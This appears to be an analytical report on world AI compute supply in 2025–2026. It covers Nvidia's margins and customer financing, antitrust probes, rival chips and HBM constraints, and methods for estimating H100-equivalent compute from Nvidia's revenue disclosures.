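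The textbook argument is stronger over several years, since today's capacity depends on earlier orders and investments. TSMC plans its factories around what customers can finance. If Nvidia had charged half as much per H100e, customers could have ordered twice as much compute with the same budgets, and TSMC would have had more reason to build early. TSMC's own slowness to expand also fits the argument. But during a boom, a monopolist that wants high prices and a cautious company that fears empty factories would both expand slowly, and the evidence on capacity doesn't show which one TSMC is.

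High margins can also increase supply, because they make it worthwhile to order chips that might not sell. Suppose a chip sells for $100, its parts cost $25, and an unsold chip is worth nothing. Ordering parts for one more chip earns $75 if it sells and loses $25 if it doesn't, so the order is worthwhile whenever the chance of a sale is above 25%. A designer with a 20% margin would need a chance above 80%. In this simple model, known as the newsvendor problem, the break-even chance is one minus the Lerner index. Nvidia can therefore justify booking capacity for demand that would be too uncertain for a low-margin designer.

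Nvidia hasn't put most of its profit into capacity, though. In the quarter to October 2026 it earned $77.5 billion in operating income and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. If competition had halved its margin, buyers would have had more money for other chips, servers and power, but Nvidia would have been less willing to guarantee suppliers' sales. The effect on compute in 2026 would have been close to zero. By 2028 or later, lower prices would probably have led to more compute if another company took on some of the risk Nvidia now carries.

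### Nvidia's financing of its customers

Nvidia has used part of its profit to help customers buy its products. In September 2025 it agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. That November it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia says this capacity runs on Nvidia systems.

Much of the more recent support consists of promises to pay if a customer can't. Nvidia gives these figures for July and August 2026:

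| Type of support | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guarantees for OpenAI's data centres in Ohio | up to $105 billion |
| Agreements with AI cloud companies | $36 billion |
| Future equity investments | $25 billion |
| Data-centre leases that Nvidia expects to pass on to others | $20 billion |
| Guarantees of AI cloud companies' leases | up to $3.5 billion |

The equity figure covers all of Nvidia's planned investments, so by July most of the $100 billion for OpenAI was no longer a future commitment, and it may never have been binding. The guarantee figures are the most Nvidia could lose, not what it expects to spend. Nvidia also lends less visibly by letting some large customers pay later. Customers owed it $63.1 billion at the end of July, and the average time to payment had risen from 45 days to 60 in one quarter.

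According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's agreements with small cloud companies commit it to pay for a minimum part of a data centre's capacity, which reassures the banks that lend to those companies. In return, Nvidia receives a share of the rental revenue above that minimum. It also earns its usual revenue from selling the chips.

Nvidia's margin makes such deals attractive. Suppose it invests $10 billion in an AI lab that spends all of it on Nvidia systems. Nvidia gets the money back as revenue, pays its suppliers about $2.5 billion, and keeps $10 billion worth of shares. If the chips would otherwise have gone unsold, the shares cost Nvidia only $2.5 billion. But in a shortage, Nvidia could have sold the same chips to another customer for cash, so the shares cost it the full $10 billion.

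Nvidia must therefore have other reasons to finance customers during a shortage. It needs buyers in later years for the parts it has already ordered, and it wants customers to keep using its chips. The agreement for the Ohio site serves both purposes. OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of data centres there for 20 years, which will contain only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. OpenAI can't move that part of its budget to Google, however cheap TPUs become.

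Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment at the site could include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, about three times the average price of an Nvidia chip in late 2025, although the higher figure includes networking and other equipment. Each GPU would have to provide 6 to 8 H100e to match the 2025 price of $16,600 per H100e. A forecaster who divided the expected revenue by the late-2025 price per chip would predict roughly three times as many GPUs as Nvidia estimates.

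Analysts have asked whether demand that depends on Nvidia's money is real. The answer doesn't affect estimates of existing compute, because TSMC made the chips and customers received them, but it matters more for forecasts. Kress told investors that "our risk is limited", partly because other customers could use the same equipment if one customer changed its plans. That is a good answer if a single lab fails, but a weaker one if demand for AI falls everywhere, because Nvidia would then lose sales and have to pay on its guarantees at the same time.

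### Antitrust cases

Competition authorities have looked into Nvidia's prices, contracts and investments since 2023, but by the end of 2025 none had forced the company to change how it sells AI chips.

The US Justice Department examined complaints that Nvidia made it hard for customers to switch to other suppliers. In September 2024, the press reported that the department had sent Nvidia a subpoena. Nvidia said that it had not received one, that it wins on merit, and that customers can choose whatever product suits them best.

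In 2024, the European Commission asked Nvidia's customers and rivals whether the company bundled its products. That December, it approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company, without conditions. It found that Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs but that customers had alternatives to Run:ai's software.

French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. In a June 2024 opinion, the French competition authority expressed concern about developers' dependence on Nvidia's software and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies that use its chips. The press reported the following month that the authority was preparing charges.

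A ruling against bundling or exclusive contracts could let buyers move more of their money to other chip designers, and it might also lower Nvidia's prices. Neither effect would increase TSMC's wafer supply, so a forecaster should expect such a ruling to add little compute until money, rather than wafer supply, is again the limit.

China's case concerns Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Chinese regulators approved the deal on condition that Nvidia keep supplying the Chinese market on fair terms, which US export controls have since made difficult. In September 2025 the regulators announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's anti-monopoly law, and they continued the investigation. Nvidia replied that it follows the law in all respects. Even a severe penalty would hardly change a forecast of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia already assumed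 no sales of data-centre AI chips in China in its revenue forecast for the quarter after October 2026.

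## Rival chips and whether they add to world supply

Nvidia can charge several times what a chip costs to make only while buyers have good reasons not to switch. Customers have stayed because of its software, the links that join its chips into racks, its yearly releases, and the availability of Nvidia chips to rent from every large cloud company. All of these advantages weakened in 2026. But rivals can take Nvidia's customers without adding much to the world's compute, because TSMC makes most of their chips too and they need the same memory.

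### What kept buyers with Nvidia

CUDA is the software that developers use to program Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia has built it up over 20 years, and it includes ready-made code for common AI tasks, tools for finding bugs, and programs that let thousands of chips train one model together. Most researchers don't write CUDA code. They describe a model in PyTorch, a free programming framework, which calls small programs named kernels to carry out each operation on the chip. A model that uses only standard operations can move to any chip that has kernels for them, but a company that has written special CUDA kernels to save time or memory has to rewrite them to switch chips.

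Amazon identified CUDA in internal documents as the main obstacle to the adoption of its chips, according to a Business Insider report relayed by 张. Amazon has since released TorchNeuron to make it easier to run PyTorch models on Trainium. Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026) argues that this removes an important obstacle but that CUDA-specific kernels still tie customers to Nvidia.

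Engineers at Meta describe the difficulty of moving software from Nvidia's chips to AMD's in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). AMD's chips run threads in groups of 64 and Nvidia's in groups of 32, so a kernel tuned for one may run badly on the other. The engineers redesigned their recommendation models and training software for AMD's MI350X instead of porting the models directly. Meta now trains such models on tens of thousands of these chips, with overall performance comparable to Nvidia's. Matrix multiplication still needs work, partly because AMD's library for it is less mature. For large language models, Meta has optimised training on clusters of just over 2,000 chips.

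AI coding agents are making it much faster to port models to rival chips. Anthropic said in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had cut the time to get a model running on AMD's MI355X from as much as 12 months to about three days (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). Claude wrote almost all of the kernels. The three days covered only prompt processing, the stage before a model starts to generate its answer, and Anthropic has an interest in advertising Claude. But Anthropic has agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's systems, which would make little sense if each new model took a year to port.

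Benchmarks by SemiAnalysis are more independent. Its *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* (2026) reports that new software raised the output of an MI355X running one Chinese model by up to 19 times between February and May 2026. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* describes a single fix that raised the speed for each user of another model from 6.6 to 78.9 tokens (pieces of text) a second. Early users therefore got a small fraction of what the chip could do. Epoch AI counts an MI355X as 2.5 H100e regardless of the state of its software.

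Coding agents also help Nvidia, which uses them to develop and test CUDA. Nvidia says that inference and agents increase the need to optimise hardware and software together, but Marshall Choy of the chip start-up Rebellions argues that CUDA no longer decides who wins in inference. Choy is probably right about large labs that run a few models for millions of users, since they can spread the cost of porting over an enormous chip budget. University groups have less reason to switch. Air Street Press projects that Nvidia's chips will account for 91% of the chip citations it tracks in AI papers in 2026.

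Nvidia's lead in linking chips has narrowed too. AMD had no equivalent of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack until it launched Helios, a rack of 72 MI455X chips, in July 2026. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) estimates that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, but this depends on AMD's guess about rental prices. Google has connected TPUs in much larger groups for years.

AMD now follows a yearly schedule like Nvidia's, with the MI500 series due in 2027 and the MI600 in 2028, but it can't yet match the volume of Nvidia's releases. Vera Rubin brought Nvidia about $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, while AMD's entire data-centre business, including general-purpose processors, had revenue of $8.5 billion in its third quarter.

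Availability is changing more slowly. Developers can rent Nvidia's chips from any large cloud company, but until 2026 they could use TPUs only in Google's cloud. Oracle will be the first other hyperscaler to offer them, with deployment starting in 2027, according to 张. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud by the end of 2027.

### The rivals and their volumes

DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts that custom chips will outsell GPUs for the first time in 2027. The 2026 figures below follow from its growth rates.

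| Type of chip | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 7.7 million | 9.1 million | 18% |
| Google TPUs | 3.4 million | 8.0 million | 134% |
| Other custom chips | 3.8 million | 7.3 million | 90% |
| Other GPUs | 0.8 million | 1.6 million | 89% |
| Total | 15.8 million | 26.0 million | 64.5% |

Google has the strongest position of any rival. Its newest generation of TPUs has separate versions for training and inference, and in the second quarter of 2026 Google began delivering complete TPU systems to customers' own data centres. These first sales were small, with most of the revenue due in 2027, according to Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi (quoted in Tunguz, 2026). By the third quarter they were a "meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Google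 counted more than 100 significant TPU customers, including AI labs and financial firms.

Amazon's volumes are harder to determine. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that the company was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (张). That is about 2.25 million a year, but the number includes Nvidia's GPUs. *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) gives annualised revenue for Amazon's custom chips, but this includes its general-purpose Graviton processors. Since Amazon doesn't yet sell these chips to other data centres, the revenue can't be compared directly with Nvidia's sales. Customers' revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton rose more than twentyfold in a year, so weak demand is unlikely to be limiting Trainium. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) connects TSMC's capacity with Amazon's decision to sell its chips.

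Microsoft skipped the two AMD GPU models after the MI300X because of unreliable Samsung memory and poor software, according to SemiAnalysis. It is now among the first users of AMD's Helios, along with Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Oracle. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reports plans for roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments in 2027. Nvidia's plans for the Ohio site imply about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, and at that rate 3 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million AMD chips. DIGITIMES's figure of 1.6 million "other GPUs" is higher but may include other companies' products.

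A million MI455Xs, with 432 gigabytes of HBM each, would need two to three times as much memory as AMD used in 2025. AMD told investors in November that demand exceeded supply and that wafers, substrates, packaging and HBM limited its growth, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

Broadcom works on Google's TPUs and is also developing a chip called Jalapeno with OpenAI, which planned to start deploying it in late 2026. 张 puts expected 2026 sales of the AI chips Broadcom develops with Google, Meta and others at $56 billion. Anthropic is also considering its own chip and has approached SK Hynix about memory for it.

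OpenAI's contracts show how much it wants to diversify its chip suppliers. Air Street Press counts 26 gigawatts in those contracts, with 10 for Nvidia systems, 10 for Broadcom's custom chips and 6 for AMD chips. Anthropic has disclosed 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems and 5 of other chips. Most of this capacity doesn't exist yet, and the Broadcom chip had not shipped in volume when Air Street Press compiled the figures in July.

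### Addition or displacement

A million more TPU v7s for Google would add the full 2.3 million H100e to world supply only if no other designer made fewer chips as a result. When demand is weak, Nvidia might lose sales to Google and cut its orders from suppliers. In a shortage, Nvidia can sell the chips that a TPU customer would have bought to someone else, so its output falls only if Google has taken parts that Nvidia would have used.

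The market in 2026 was short of chips, not customers. In Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, Jassy expects Amazon to lack the capacity to meet demand in both 2026 and 2027. The effect of a rival's chip therefore depends mainly on manufacturing inputs:

net addition = compute of the rival's chips − compute of the Nvidia chips that the same inputs would have made

Suppose HBM is the scarcest input, all of it is sold, and Nvidia would use whatever rival chips didn't take to make B300s. A million TPU v7s need 192 million gigabytes, enough for 667,000 B300s, or 1.67 million H100e. The TPUs provide about 2.3 million H100e, so they add only 0.63 million to world supply, or 27% of their own compute. Trainium2s would reduce world supply, because they provide less rated compute per gigabyte than B300s do.

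A rival's chips add more to world supply when they use inputs that Nvidia can't or doesn't want to use. In 2025 Google's N3 TPUs didn't compete directly for wafers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which used N5, but Nvidia's Rubin chips also need N3. Other companies could use the N5 lines that Nvidia leaves, unless TSMC converts them to N3 first. Even if those lines stay on N5, their wafers are of little use to a chip designer that can't get HBM.

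Groq and Cerebras, two US designers of inference chips, avoid HBM by storing the data a model needs in memory on the logic die. This makes their chips very fast for some tasks but limits how much data each can hold. When HBM supply limits world chip output, such chips can add almost their full compute to the total, although those made at TSMC still use its wafers. So far they serve small markets, and Nvidia acquired Groq's technology and many of its staff in December 2025.

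Designers can also get more compute from the same memory. Nvidia is considering versions of its next chip, Rubin Ultra, with less HBM, according to DIGITIMES. If Nvidia goes ahead, the TPU's advantage in compute per gigabyte will shrink, and moving memory from Nvidia to Google will add less to the world's total compute.

Over a longer period, rivals can add compute the same way Nvidia can, by placing orders that persuade suppliers to expand. AMD said in November that it had secured more supply for 2027 than it had three months earlier, but the extra supply may have come from other customers' share.

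DIGITIMES's forecast for 2027 fits the view that a shared supply sets the total. If CoWoS capacity rises from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000 during 2027, the year's output will be about 65% higher than in 2026, almost the same as the 64.5% growth DIGITIMES forecasts for chips. The match is partly a coincidence, because larger packages reduce the number of chips per wafer and not all of these chips use CoWoS. It is still a good reason not to add the rivals' growth to a separate forecast in which Nvidia gets all the parts it wants. DIGITIMES also warns of shortages of glass cloth, substrates and circuit boards, which Nvidia and its rivals all need.

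### Huawei and Cambricon

China's chipmakers are the main source of AI chips outside TSMC. Huawei shipped 812,000 AI chips in 2025 and Cambricon shipped about 116,000, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* in Tom's Hardware. Both figures are close to Epoch AI's estimates. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, shipped 265,000.

At the average speed of the Huawei chips in Epoch AI's data, Huawei's shipments come to about 540,000 H100e. Cambricon adds about 30,000, and together they make up between 5% and 6% of the compute sold worldwide that year. The research firm TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026. At that growth rate, and with no change in speed per chip, the two companies would add about half a million H100e a year. Their share of world sales would still shrink, because total compute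 sales have been growing about 150% a year.

Huawei depends on SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has no EUV machines. SMIC has to expose the finest layers several times with older equipment, and each additional step takes time and can introduce defects. Huawei doesn't publish its yields, but they affect how many wafers it needs. Its 910C contains two logic dies. For example, if 80 dies fit on a wafer and 40% work, each wafer is enough for 16 chips, so a million chips need 62,500 wafers. At a 20% yield, they need 125,000. Past shipments aren't a reliable guide to what SMIC can make, because some of those chips contained dies made by TSMC.

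Memory may be the harder limit. A million 910Cs, with 128 gigabytes of HBM each, would need nearly 6% of what the world produced in 2025. Export controls prevent Huawei from buying HBM openly from the three main producers, so it has to use old stocks or Chinese memory. CXMT, the leading Chinese DRAM maker, started on HBM years after SK Hynix and Samsung.

The AI chips China makes mostly add to world supply. Nvidia can't use SMIC's wafers, and when a Chinese company buys from Huawei instead of Nvidia, Nvidia can use the freed parts for customers elsewhere. Huawei's chips may, however, displace phone processors that SMIC could have made on the same lines.

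### Samsung and Intel as second sources

Samsung and Intel make about a tenth of the world's leading-edge wafers, roughly the share that AI chips used in 2025. But both companies need much of their capacity for their own processors, and lower yields mean fewer usable chips per wafer.

Samsung looks like the more complete alternative, because it also makes HBM and packages chips. In 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's next AI chip at a new factory in Texas. The order shows that a large customer will trust Samsung with an important design. But Tesla's chip is mainly for cars and robots, so the order doesn't prove that Samsung could make a chip as large as Nvidia's with good yields.

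Intel can add to supply soonest through packaging. Google or Amazon can have TSMC make the dies and Intel join them to the memory, which reduces demand for TSMC's CoWoS packaging but not for its N3 manufacturing process. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel in September 2025, but the agreement covered jointly designed products, not orders for Intel to manufacture Nvidia's GPUs.

Neither foundry could replace TSMC quickly, because a designer would have to redo the physical layout, test the first chips and raise the yield. A company that decided to switch at the end of 2026 would probably get few chips before 2029. Those chips would still need HBM, so a second foundry adds to world output only once memory is no longer the scarcest input. Until then, it is mainly useful as insurance and for bargaining with TSMC.

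### How quickly Nvidia's share could fall

The argument for a rapid fall in Nvidia's share starts with price. An H100e from Nvidia costs more than three times what Google pays for the same computing power from its TPUs, and AI agents are removing much of the software work that used to justify paying the difference. The largest labs have already signed contracts in which Nvidia is a minority supplier. Google and Amazon, which used to keep their chips in their own data centres, are starting to compete for Nvidia's other customers.

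DIGITIMES's numbers imply that Nvidia's share of high-end chips will fall from 49% in 2026 to 35% in 2027. If an Nvidia chip provides twice as much compute as the average rival chip, Nvidia's share of compute will fall from 66% to 52%. The factor of two is an assumption, but it gives a 2026 share close to Epoch AI's most recent estimates. Nvidia's share has never fallen that much in a year since the data began to cover all the main designers.

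Limited memory supply is the best reason to doubt that rival chips will add to world supply. Eight million TPUs with as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as TPU v7 would need 1.5 billion gigabytes, about eight times what Google used in 2025. Nvidia's 9.1 million chips would need another 2.6 billion if each had as much as a B300. Together, the two companies would use almost twice the HBM the world produced in 2025. Memory makers have already sold their 2027 output, much of it to Nvidia.

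Nvidia's forecast also conflicts with DIGITIMES's. Nvidia expects revenue to grow about 75% in fiscal 2028, which covers nearly the same period as calendar 2027. If it sold only 18% more chips, it would have to earn 48% more per chip. Higher prices and more networking could account for part of that, but Nvidia probably expects to ship more chips than DIGITIMES does. Google and Amazon still spend a large part of their capital budgets on Nvidia's products.

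Nvidia's share of compute will probably decline in 2027, but a fall to 52% would require Google to obtain far more memory than its past purchases suggest. Even a large shift would change the world total much less than it would change Nvidia's share. Suppose Nvidia had 65 of every 100 H100e and gave up the HBM for 13 of them, and Google used that memory for TPU v7s. Google would get about 18 H100e, so the world total would rise by about 5% and Nvidia's share would fall to just under 50%.

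## Estimating the compute that exists from Nvidia's accounts

To estimate how much a shift towards rival chips would change the world's total AI compute, forecasters need a figure for that total. Nobody keeps a register of AI chips, and Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many it sells. But it reports its revenue every quarter, so estimates of world compute start from that revenue and add other designers' chips using weaker evidence.

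### From revenue to H100e

Epoch AI applies the same calculation to each quarter since 2022:

chips of one model = data-centre revenue × compute share × hardware share × model's share ÷ price per chip

For example, in the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.21 billion, of which $43.03 billion came from compute and $8.19 billion from networking, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Epoch AI leaves out the networking revenue, which comes from switches and cables.

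Compute revenue also includes some software and cloud services. These brought in about $2 billion in 2024, against roughly $100 billion for all compute, so Epoch AI assumes hardware makes up 95% to 99% of compute revenue. At 97%, hardware revenue for the quarter was $41.7 billion. Some of that came from other server components, because Nvidia sells some complete servers. Epoch AI allows for those components by widening its price ranges rather than subtracting them.

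The next step is to divide the revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. Hopper chips brought in about $2 billion that quarter, according to VectorShift, which summarises earnings calls. That leaves $39.7 billion for Blackwell. Nvidia said the B300 made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue, or about $26.5 billion, so the B200 brought in about $13.2 billion.

Epoch AI's central price estimates imply that Nvidia sold about 616,000 B300s at $43,000 each, 358,000 B200s at $37,000 and 78,000 Hoppers at $25,600. Counting each B300 or B200 as 2.5 H100 equivalents and each Hopper as one gives a total of 2.5 million. Epoch AI's own estimate is 2.37 million for July to September, a period that starts and ends a month earlier.

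How revenue is divided among chip models matters most when Nvidia is selling two generations at once. A billion dollars buys about 39,000 H100e in Hoppers but 68,000 in B200s, so assigning revenue to the wrong generation skews the compute estimate even if the total revenue is correct. Epoch AI accounts for such errors with the same kind of simulation it used in its component study, and most of the resulting 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate.

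### The check against Nvidia's own count

Jensen Huang gave outsiders a rare chance to test the method by disclosing how many Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped up to October 2025, excluding China. The last row below counts each Blackwell as 2.5 H100e.

| | Huang | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
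| Both, in chips | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.5 million | 10.65 million | −7% |

Huang gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs because he counted dies instead of packages. Epoch AI's 2.54 million packages contain 5.1 million dies, which is too far below 6 million for rounding to explain the gap.

The Hopper result is weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's disclosure, so its estimate is not fully independent of his. The two also differ on revenue. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, while Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper. At $25,000 each, that would mean 5 million chips, compared with Huang's 4 million. The extra $26 billion could reflect rounding by Huang, sales of server parts or of the L40 (a cheaper data-centre GPU), or revenue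 that belonged to the A100 or Blackwell.

If some of the revenue counted as Hopper sales came from Blackwell, that would also help explain why the Blackwell count is too low. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent about $8.4 billion at $28,000 each. At the model's average Blackwell price of $39,200, that revenue would account for about 215,000 Blackwells, nearly half the shortfall. An average Blackwell price of $36,000, which is within Epoch AI's range, would account for the rest. Nvidia did sell some cheaper versions, including the B100, a less powerful Blackwell. If these cheaper versions explain the lower price, the missing chips also provided less compute than the table assumes.

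### What Nvidia reports now

In May 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it was replacing its five revenue categories with two, Data Center and Edge Computing. Our World in Data (2026) compared eight quarters in both formats and found that Edge Computing equals the sum of the old categories outside the data centre. The data-centre series is therefore still comparable over time.

Nvidia's revenue table for the quarters up to July 2026 splits data-centre sales by type of customer instead of into compute and networking, as does secwatch.observer's summary of the October results. The customer split helps to estimate who owns the chips but not how many there are. The customer groups have also changed. Nvidia first attributed $37.4 billion of sales in its April 2026 quarter to customers other than hyperscalers, but its table three months later put the amount at $32.2 billion.

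Networking's share of data-centre revenue rose from 11% in fiscal 2025 to 16% in fiscal 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. For the quarter to April 2026, the first under the new format, gentic.news reports networking revenue of $14.8 billion, or 20%. A forecaster who still used the fiscal 2025 share would count about 11% too many chips.

Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, which was 17% of Nvidia's revenue and 19% of its data-centre revenue. Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia didn't say how many Rubin systems it had shipped or at what average price. It is also unclear how much of the $20 billion was for networking inside the racks.

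### An estimate for the quarter to October 2026

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter, about 93% of its total. If networking was again 20% of that and hardware made up 97% of the rest, Nvidia sold $83.5 billion of computing hardware. If Rubin made up 19% of those hardware sales, the remaining $68 billion came from older chips, which the calculation treats as B300s.

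Epoch AI estimates the price of a B300 at $38,000 to $49,000. The table's prices for Rubin are assumptions, given per H100e. The high-price case uses $17,000, the same as for a B300. The middle case uses $10,000, which assumes that the price falls by about 40% again, as it did from Hopper to Blackwell. The low-price case assumes a steeper fall, to $7,000.

| | Low prices | Middle | High prices |
|---|---|---|---|
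| Price of a B300 | $38,000 | $43,000 | $49,000 |
| B300s sold | 1.79 million | 1.58 million | 1.39 million |
| H100e from B300s | 4.5 million | 4.0 million | 3.5 million |
| Rubin price per H100e | $7,000 | $10,000 | $17,000 |
| H100e from Rubin | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 0.9 million |
| Total H100e | 6.7 million | 5.5 million | 4.4 million |

The middle case is 2.2 times the compute sold in the same quarter of 2025, close to the 2.1-fold growth in data-centre revenue. Rubin accounts for less than a fifth of the revenue but more than half of the gap between the lowest and highest estimates, so a reliable Rubin price would improve the estimate more than better data on Blackwell. Raising or lowering the networking share by four percentage points would change the total by 5%.

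Nvidia's compute revenue has also become a less accurate measure of GPU sales. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that its Groq inference chip was in full production and that SpaceXAI would deploy its Vera general-purpose processors. If separate sales of such chips made up 5% of compute revenue, the GPU estimate would be about 5% too high.

TSMC's packaging capacity provides a rough check. The chips sold in this quarter were packaged between about June and August, when TSMC could probably process around 100,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Half of three months' output is 150,000 wafers, which is enough for 2.25 million B300-size chips at 15 per wafer, or 1.35 million at the nine per wafer implied by Morgan Stanley's forecast. The middle case requires 1.58 million B300s and, if a Rubin costs at least as much as a B300, no more than 360,000 Rubins, for a total of up to about 1.9 million chips. All three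 cases fall within the range, so this check could reveal an error by a factor of two, but not one of 20%.

To estimate the world total, a forecaster divides Nvidia's compute by its share of that total. The middle estimate implies 8.5 million H100e for the quarter if Nvidia's share was 65%, or 10 million if it had dropped to 55%. The accuracy of the result depends on how well forecasters can count other designers' chips.

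### The evidence for other designers

Epoch AI starts its estimate for Google's TPUs from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year and indicated that about 65% of it, or $13 billion, came from custom chips and the rest from networking. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of the custom chip revenue to Google. The growth in Google's capital spending suggests a similar amount, $12 billion to $13 billion.

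The number of TPUs this money bought is less certain. Epoch AI estimates what each model costs to make and adds a gross margin of 50% to 65% for Broadcom. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would then sell for between $10,000 and $14,300, and the same money would buy 43% more chips at the lower price than at the higher one. For TPU v7, Epoch AI's central price is about $12,000. One research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money. Epoch AI also has to estimate how production is split among TPU models, largely from conversations with industry experts.

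AMD reports a single data-centre revenue figure that combines AI chips and general-purpose processors. That figure was $4.34 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that AI chips made up 40% to 53% of it. The firmest evidence is AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.

Amazon publishes even less about Trainium. The best evidence is its statement in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI notes that this could mean either delivered or running, and that the count appears to date from February rather than the end of December. It suggests allowing about 10% for these ambiguities. Amazon's older chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 ranges from 200,000 to 1 million, but each chip has only about 30% of a Trainium2's rated speed.

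For Huawei, Epoch AI compares other analysts' estimates, which differ widely. SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of the powerful 910C chips and 152,000 of the older 910B for 2025, while the research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis and estimates 530,000 H100e, while Bernstein's numbers would give about 390,000. The difference is large for Huawei but only about 1% of the compute sold worldwide that year.

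Cambricon, the smallest designer in the database, provides the most direct count. Its annual report lists 117,436 units sold in 2025, from which Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres. The chip's speed is less certain because the conversion to H100e relies on a figure from a press article.

### How Nvidia's share affects the error

When one company sells most of the compute, one set of accounts covers most of the total. If the errors for Nvidia and its rivals all point the same way, the error in the world estimate is:

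world error = Nvidia's share × Nvidia error + rivals' share × rivals' error

Suppose the estimate for Nvidia could be wrong by 10% and the estimates for everyone else by 40%. If Nvidia has 65% of compute, the world total could be wrong by 21%. If it has 52%, the share implied by DIGITIMES's forecast for 2027, the total could be wrong by 24%. Some errors would cancel out in practice, but the uncertainty would still grow as Nvidia's share fell.

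Better disclosure by rivals could reverse this. Google now sells TPU systems to outside customers and may have to tell investors more about them, while Nvidia has made its sales figures harder to convert into chip counts. A single sentence from Amazon about Trainium2 improved the estimate for that chip more than months of outside research had.

The concentration of manufacturing at TSMC also helps, whichever designer sells the most chips. An analyst who knew TSMC's packaging output could calculate an upper limit on the number of AI chips it makes for all its customers combined, though outsiders can only estimate that output.

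### Quarters, inventories, retirements and delays

Nvidia's financial quarters end about a month after calendar quarters. When compute sales grow 2.5-fold a year, or about 8% a month, treating August to October as July to September overstates the calendar quarter's sales by about 8%. Epoch AI avoids most of this error by spreading each fiscal quarter's chips evenly over its months and then regrouping the months into calendar quarters. With smooth growth, the remaining error is less than 1%. It would be larger in a quarter when a new chip generation arrived, because sales can then change abruptly from month to month.

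Differences in quarter length can also distort growth rates. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter after October 2026, 12% more than the $115.8 billion it had just reported. But that quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so revenue per week would grow by only 4%.

Counts of chips made and chips sold can differ because of inventories. Nvidia's inventories grew from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July, while the products it sold over those six months cost $44.5 billion. Measured by cost, Nvidia took in about 23% more than it delivered. Some of the increase was memory and unfinished chips, and higher memory prices inflated the value. A count based on components would include these parts, while a count based on revenue leaves them out until Nvidia sells them. A count based on revenue can also include chips too early, because Nvidia may have sold the chips waiting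 at server manufacturers months before a data centre receives them.

Leaving out retirements causes only a small error while growth is fast. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, the estimate would be about 7% too high even if every chip stopped working after three years. Few seem to stop that early. On its November 2025 earnings call, Nvidia said customers were fully using their installed chips, including the Ampere generation, which it began shipping in 2020. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, however, chips over three years old would eventually make up 30% of the total, and forecasters would need to know how long chips last.

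Delays between delivery and use matter more. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell racks took. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a one-month delay makes the compute in use 7% smaller than the compute delivered, and a two-month delay makes it 14% smaller. If a lack of electricity held up every chip for six months, it would be 37% smaller. The first two reductions are similar in size to the model's 7% gap with Huang's figures, so an estimate of compute in use needs a separate correction for these delays.

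### Counting data centres instead

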